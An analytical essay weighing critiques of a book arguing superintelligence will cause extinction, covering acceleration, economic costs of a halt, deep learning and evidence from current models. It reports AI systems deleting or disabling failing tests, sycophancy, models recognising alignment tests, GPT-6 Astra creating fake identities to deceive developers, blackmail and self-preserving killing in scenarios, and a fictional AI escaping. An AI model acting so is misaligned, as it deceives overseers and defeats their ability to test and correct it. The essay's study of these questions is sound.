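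More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight and upward-bending curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Three of the four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attribute to reasoning models. This counts against steady progress more than against Collier's argument, which only needs progress to be continuous, and continuous progress can still accelerate sharply.

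AI may also be speeding up AI research, but the effect is hard to measure. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, listed self-reported gains in researchers' productivity of around four times in the Mythos Preview model's system card and around two times in METR's own work with the researcher Becker. Both figures came with strong warnings to treat them cautiously. METR also thought it plausible that AI agents can solve many textbook problems well but cannot improve the highly optimised algorithms behind the most advanced models.

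The case for gradualism may depend less on how fast AI improves than on whether people can still trust what they learn from testing weaker AIs. For a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. If a model knows when people are testing its alignment, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Still, the researchers found this before any AI had taken over the world, which is the sort of early warning Collier was counting on, though her argument also depends on people acting on it.

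### What a halt would cost

How certain extinction seems affects which policies look sensible. Collier wrote that, in the view of more mainstream safety organisations, the book's policies "would tank the global economy". If extinction is nearly certain without them, almost any economic damage is justified, but if it's one possibility among several, that damage has to be weighed against what less damaging measures might achieve.

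Harms doubted that monitoring chips would wreck the economy. Eight top GPUs cost over $200,000, and few people keep dozens of them at home. The chips are specialised and run mostly in data centres, so he expected tracking them to have little effect on anyone else. People could keep using the AI tools they already have, and Yudkowsky and Soares support exceptions for medical AI with proper oversight. Harms granted that the world would miss out on gains from the next generation of AI, but he didn't think this counted as making people poorer, since ordinary growth would continue. He didn't think a fall in Nvidia's share price counted either.

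Several commenters thought he was underestimating the cost. One estimated that more than 10 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depended on AI, and that AI investment made up perhaps 20 percent of American economic growth. This commenter expected a large market crash and possibly a small recession, but wasn't sure whether that amounted to "tanking" the world economy. Another thought it clearly didn't, because governments often pass policies that reduce growth by as much. A third worried more about the long term, because slower growth keeps much of humanity poor. This commenter thought losing a couple of percentage points of growth a year worldwide would be very costly, but plausibly worth it.

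Harms's figures cover only the tracking of chips, which probably would be cheap. Most of the cost would come from the ban on further development that the tracking would enforce. By these estimates, "tank the global economy" was an exaggeration, but Harms was too optimistic in suggesting that most people wouldn't notice. One commenter pointed out that a rival plan, associated with the safety group Redwood Research, would have a similar though probably smaller cost. That plan would let AI speed up AI research thirtyfold, then halt capability improvements until someone had solved alignment.

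Supporting a halt doesn't require the book's near-certainty. Mowshowitz said that even if he believed Nostream's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, he would favour not building superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to do that. Near-certainty matters more as a reason to dismiss everything short of a halt. Shlegeris, who thinks people can reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, finds relatively incremental measures much more promising.

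Gradual progress gives people more time to learn, but it also makes stopping more expensive if AI becomes more important to the economy every year. The commenter who warned about a hidden point of no return observed that far less of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier, and asked whether the economic objection to a ban would be weaker or stronger in another five.

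## Does modern deep learning weaken the book's argument?

According to Collier, Yudkowsky had concluded by 2006 that a superintelligence would have alien values, though he expected programmers to write it by hand. The book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that AIs are grown through training. Collier argues that either a superintelligence will have alien values however people build it, in which case the chapters about training prove nothing, or the method matters, in which case the conclusion should have changed when the method did.

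Collier says Yudkowsky used to argue that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself, and that Soares still believed this in 2022. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms wrote that, as far as he remembered, this was never the argument. He recalled the argument being that nobody knew how to write the right values into a program, or how to write a process that would end up with them. People at MIRI did worry about values drifting, but Harms couldn't remember a time when that was Yudkowsky's only worry.

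Collier also says that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks for years, like most AI researchers at the time, and she gives him credit for admitting the mistake. But a commenter on the EA Forum quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky also rejected the traditional alternative, "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI), which works by explicit logical rules. He wrote that it wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. Yarrow Bouchard had claimed in the same thread that Yudkowsky still preferred this older approach to deep learning in about 2015 or 2016. In January 2026 Bouchard found the Facebook comments behind the claim and warned readers to treat it as unreliable memory.

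Harms agreed with Collier that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on any particular design, but gave several reasons for the book to discuss modern deep learning. Discussing it shows that the authors know how modern AI works, and general readers have heard of ChatGPT. These are good reasons for a popular book to include it, but only his other reasons support the book's conclusion. Today's systems show how little researchers understand about what goes on inside an AI, and which tools developers have for aligning one. So the chapters on training can be evidence that today's developers will fail, even if Yudkowsky expected others to fail for different reasons.

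### What deep learning adds to the problem

A LessWrong commenter thought Collier had missed a change in the argument, and distinguished two problems. The first, which was the main worry earlier, is that an AI that learns to think better may revise its own goals, so its designers have to make those goals stable. MIRI hoped to solve this with enough understanding and careful design, and for a while worked on such designs. Deep learning adds a second problem, which is getting the intended goals into the AI to begin with. Developers adjust a network until it behaves well, but it may end up pursuing something other than what they intended.

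The commenter said that, contrary to Collier's assumption, goals can be unstable without an intelligence explosion, because ordinary people revise how they think all the time, and that either problem could lead to disaster without the other. The commenter also said that deep learning had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. They remembered him calling its success a small piece of good news, because models reason in readable text, and a large piece of bad news, because nobody can interpret what happens inside them, but they couldn't find the post.

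Harms quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky that fits this account. Yudkowsky used to stress that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that cared about love, fun and consciousness but not about music or freedom might still make a terrible future. He said the book spends less time on this because current technology isn't good enough to get even that close. He now expects training to get some of an AI's values roughly right in familiar situations, but he expects that in other situations, what the AI wants most will be very different from what its developers hoped.

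This is a good answer to Collier's claim that nothing about the core story has changed. The reasons for expecting disaster changed, and the conclusion could hardly become more pessimistic. Someone who already puts the chance of disaster at 95 percent can raise it by at most five percentage points. But that estimate could still have fallen a long way, and the two-problem reply doesn't explain why deep learning gave so little reason to lower it.

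Sabien argued that the design was never decisive. Sabien, a MIRI employee who couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority, described him as fairly agnostic about how anyone would build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky would guess that one approach was more promising than another, but with a "casual shrug". He cared more about how powerful the system was and how precisely its makers could specify its goals. In Sabien's account, systems able to end wars and invent longevity technology are far easier to build without concern for humans than with it. Yudkowsky had been saying that alignment would be hard even if engineers thoroughly understood a machine's parts, and deep learning made the problem worse because they don't.

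Sabien compared this to playing chess against Stockfish. A spectator can't predict the program's moves but can be very confident that it will win. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky's mistake about neural networks concerned an intermediate step and doesn't undermine his prediction of the outcome.

Another commenter accused Sabien of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then going back to a bold one. The commenter thought it quite reasonable to say that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, or even that it will "win", but the book says that it will almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter could imagine an unsafe AI that didn't kill everybody, one that won and then cut a deal with humans, and one that cared about nothing and simply did what people told it. The commenter thought MIRI would need to rely on details of how real AI works to rule these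 out, and that MIRI's record of predictions about those details would then matter.

Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims and warned against trusting one's own ability to imagine good outcomes. That's sensible advice, but it applies equally to imagining bad ones. The comparison with Stockfish has a similar gap, because Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning, whereas a superintelligence's goals are what's in dispute. An argument that holds for every possible design can establish that alignment is difficult, but it's much harder to see how it could establish that extinction would follow.

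### Do developers get what they train for?

The book mainly compares deep learning to the natural selection that left humans craving ice cream. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think this is the wrong comparison. They run a company called Mechanize and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

They argue that people do get what they train for. Evolution can only change an animal's genome, which holds far less information than its brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network, in which case it's no surprise if the network has odd quirks. Gradient descent, they say, is closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone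 thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

This weakens the ice cream example considerably. But fine control over a network's numbers only helps if the developers reward the right thing. A commenter under Harms's post said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had several times in half an hour ignored clear instructions and done something "incredibly sketchy" to get a result that passed only on a technicality, such as deleting tests that its code was failing. If training had rewarded code for passing tests, the developers got almost exactly what they trained for, even though they didn't want it.

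### Human text, flattery and Sydney

Collier gives a more direct reason to think deep learning helps. The most capable AIs learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When they have acted against people's interests, she doesn't find their motives very alien. Chatbots that flatter users into dependency or even psychosis, for example, do it because flattery keeps people engaged, and engagement makes money.

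A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in the comments, had spent several months studying this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The leading explanation differs slightly from Collier's. People rate answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers the second model rates highly. If people like flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter. The employee thought even this explanation was far from certain, and pointed to a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues that tested it, probably the best paper on the subject.

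If the explanation is right, sycophancy should increase as the chatbot is pushed harder towards high scores. By the employee's reading, only one of three kinds of sycophancy rose in one experiment, and two of three rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The models were already quite sycophantic when that stage began. The employee argued that nobody knew enough about why models flatter to draw lessons about superintelligence from the behavior, but didn't claim that the explanation, or Collier's, was false.

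The book's online supplement mentions a later case, in which ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, but this doesn't settle the question either. It suggests that a developer's choices can make flattery much worse, but a company's wish for engagement doesn't explain what happens inside the model. Collier was too confident about the cause. But if nobody knows why a chatbot flatters people, flattery is also poor evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about alien drives. The employee called the evidence from current models a mix of promising and scary.

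Collier makes a similar point about Sydney. Even if its jealous rage was alien, developers have since dealt with that kind of behaviour reasonably well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and open hostility like Sydney's was "vanishingly rare". She agrees that techniques which worked on a small model from 2023 might not work on more capable ones, but she objects that the book uses Sydney as a warning without mentioning "the well-known fact that present solutions exist".

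Harms doubted that Sydney was jealous in any human sense, or even that it was an agent with motives. He also thought the record since then was worse than Collier made it sound. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had called itself "MechaHitler". Some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and coding assistants had quietly disabled tests they couldn't pass. None of these cases involved hostility like Sydney's, but AI systems can go wrong without it.

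Harms then said it wasn't well known that anyone had solved alignment for current models, and offered to bet on it and to survey alignment researchers. One commenter objected that Collier had never claimed this, and that by "present solutions" she meant solutions to behaviour like Sydney's. The commenter agreed that current models fail badly at alignment in many other ways, but thought the bet was inappropriate because it was about a different claim. The paragraph before the one Harms quoted shows that the objection is correct.

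Another commenter replied that if Collier meant only this, her point did nothing to reduce the danger. If researchers got each generation of models only halfway to alignment, and each partial fix failed to solve the next generation's problems, they would still fail when it mattered. The first commenter agreed, but Collier was criticising how the book presents its evidence, and a reader who learns about Sydney should also learn what happened next.

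Clara Collier went further in the comments, saying she couldn't think of many cases in which people had failed to align an existing system because the problem was technically too hard. Developers had fixed Sydney and MechaHitler. Some misbehaviour, such as ChatGPT's worst flattery, was a predictable result of what the company wanted. She thought other problems, including most cases of AI psychosis, would be fairly easy to reduce with current techniques, because models already differ a lot in how often they cause them. Judging by the past, she thought people might have little to fear technically but "screw things up anyway" through laziness or the pursuit of power.

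She added that alignment might still prove technically hard if future AIs have to meet a much higher standard, a view she didn't find unreasonable, but that past failures couldn't establish this. She also distinguished between people who find every strange behaviour alarming, because they think alignment has to be perfect, and people who worry about scheming and deception but not about a model that misunderstands instructions in bizarre ways. Someone else in the thread thought that none of the known problems was extremely hard to fix, but that catching all of them before release might be.

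### GPT-6.1 Astra

A year later, OpenAI had a problem of the kind that Collier considers serious. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly in OpenAI's alignment tests. It deceived people more readily than its predecessors and was quicker to overstep its instructions to get a job done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model didn't check back for further directions.

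People who share Collier's view could take this as good news. OpenAI tested the model, found the problem while it was still correctable and gave up a launch one day before its annual developer conference. It said it would keep the same base model for future versions and work on the failings. That looks like the cycle of failure and repair that gradualists expect, as long as OpenAI removes the deception rather than teaching the model to conceal it. It is hard to tell which has happened when models increasingly recognise alignment tests.

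Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that the more capable model behaved worse. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. GPT-6 Astra also misbehaved. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

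Shelving a release also wouldn't have stopped Sable, which escapes during an overnight run at the company that built it. Jain said OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too, but Jackson writes that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and that its agents have targeted outside organisations.

The case fits poorly with Collier's claim that failures so far have mostly been easy to fix or a matter of priorities. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix GPT-6.1 Astra by October but didn't, and perhaps couldn't. One scrapped release doesn't show that deception is impossible to fix, but it does make it harder to blame every failure on companies not trying.

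### Does the book accept only favourable evidence?

Collier's broadest charge is that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". She says that Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that support their argument and "retreat to the realm of pure reason" when the facts don't support it. In her account, they cite Sydney but leave out the fixes that followed, and they treat training methods as a reason to expect alien values without treating human text as a reason to expect familiar ones. Sabien replies that they had already dealt with human text. This counts against the charge that they ignored it, though Collier could still find their answer unconvincing.

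Barnett and colleagues make a similar charge but go further, calling the theory unfalsifiable and closer to theology than science. They found effectively no empirical research in the chapter on why AIs would be misaligned, though it has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink. They want the theory to predict something about existing AIs, and don't ask for proof from a superintelligence that hasn't been built yet.

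Barnett and his co-authors found six kinds of evidence in the supplement: Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming, several models choosing to kill a person in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding, MechaHitler, ChatGPT's flattery, and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say this list is just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and not if it's easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and his co-authors think all six are distinctly human, noting for example that Hitler was a real person.

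The reply is clever, but it has the fault they complain about. A "human drives" theory is as hard to refute as an alien one, because humans have done so many terrible things that almost any misbehaviour will resemble one of them. The theory isn't very reassuring either. One EA Forum commenter thought the question of alienness was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would probably be dangerous too.

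They also weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They write that it "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. A theory that predicts this is falsifiable, and they have some evidence against it. But Harms had already explained why an AI too weak to take over might have no reason to plot. Other commenters defended the book's use of theory similarly, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems and that a logical argument can still give reason to worry before then.

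That may well be true, but anyone making an argument about behaviour that hasn't appeared yet should still say what evidence would count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the most obvious candidate, friendly behaviour, because developers train chatbots to act friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and his co-authors answer that by this reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies, but it does show that ordinary good conduct could do little to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds.

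Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict from its training. A better test of this claim is whether researchers can predict how new models will behave in unfamiliar situations, and then find the reasons inside the models. Repeated success would cast serious doubt on the claim. The MIRI employee who wrote about flattery listed the lack of these abilities as grounds for caution.

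Barnett and his co-authors rely on a trend from GPT-1 to GPT-5, in which models became much more controllable as OpenAI found and patched problems. A series of more capable models that were harder to control would be evidence against their argument, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra look like the start of one. Collier's position would be hardest to defend if developers with ample time and money tried hard to remove deception from their models and it kept coming back.
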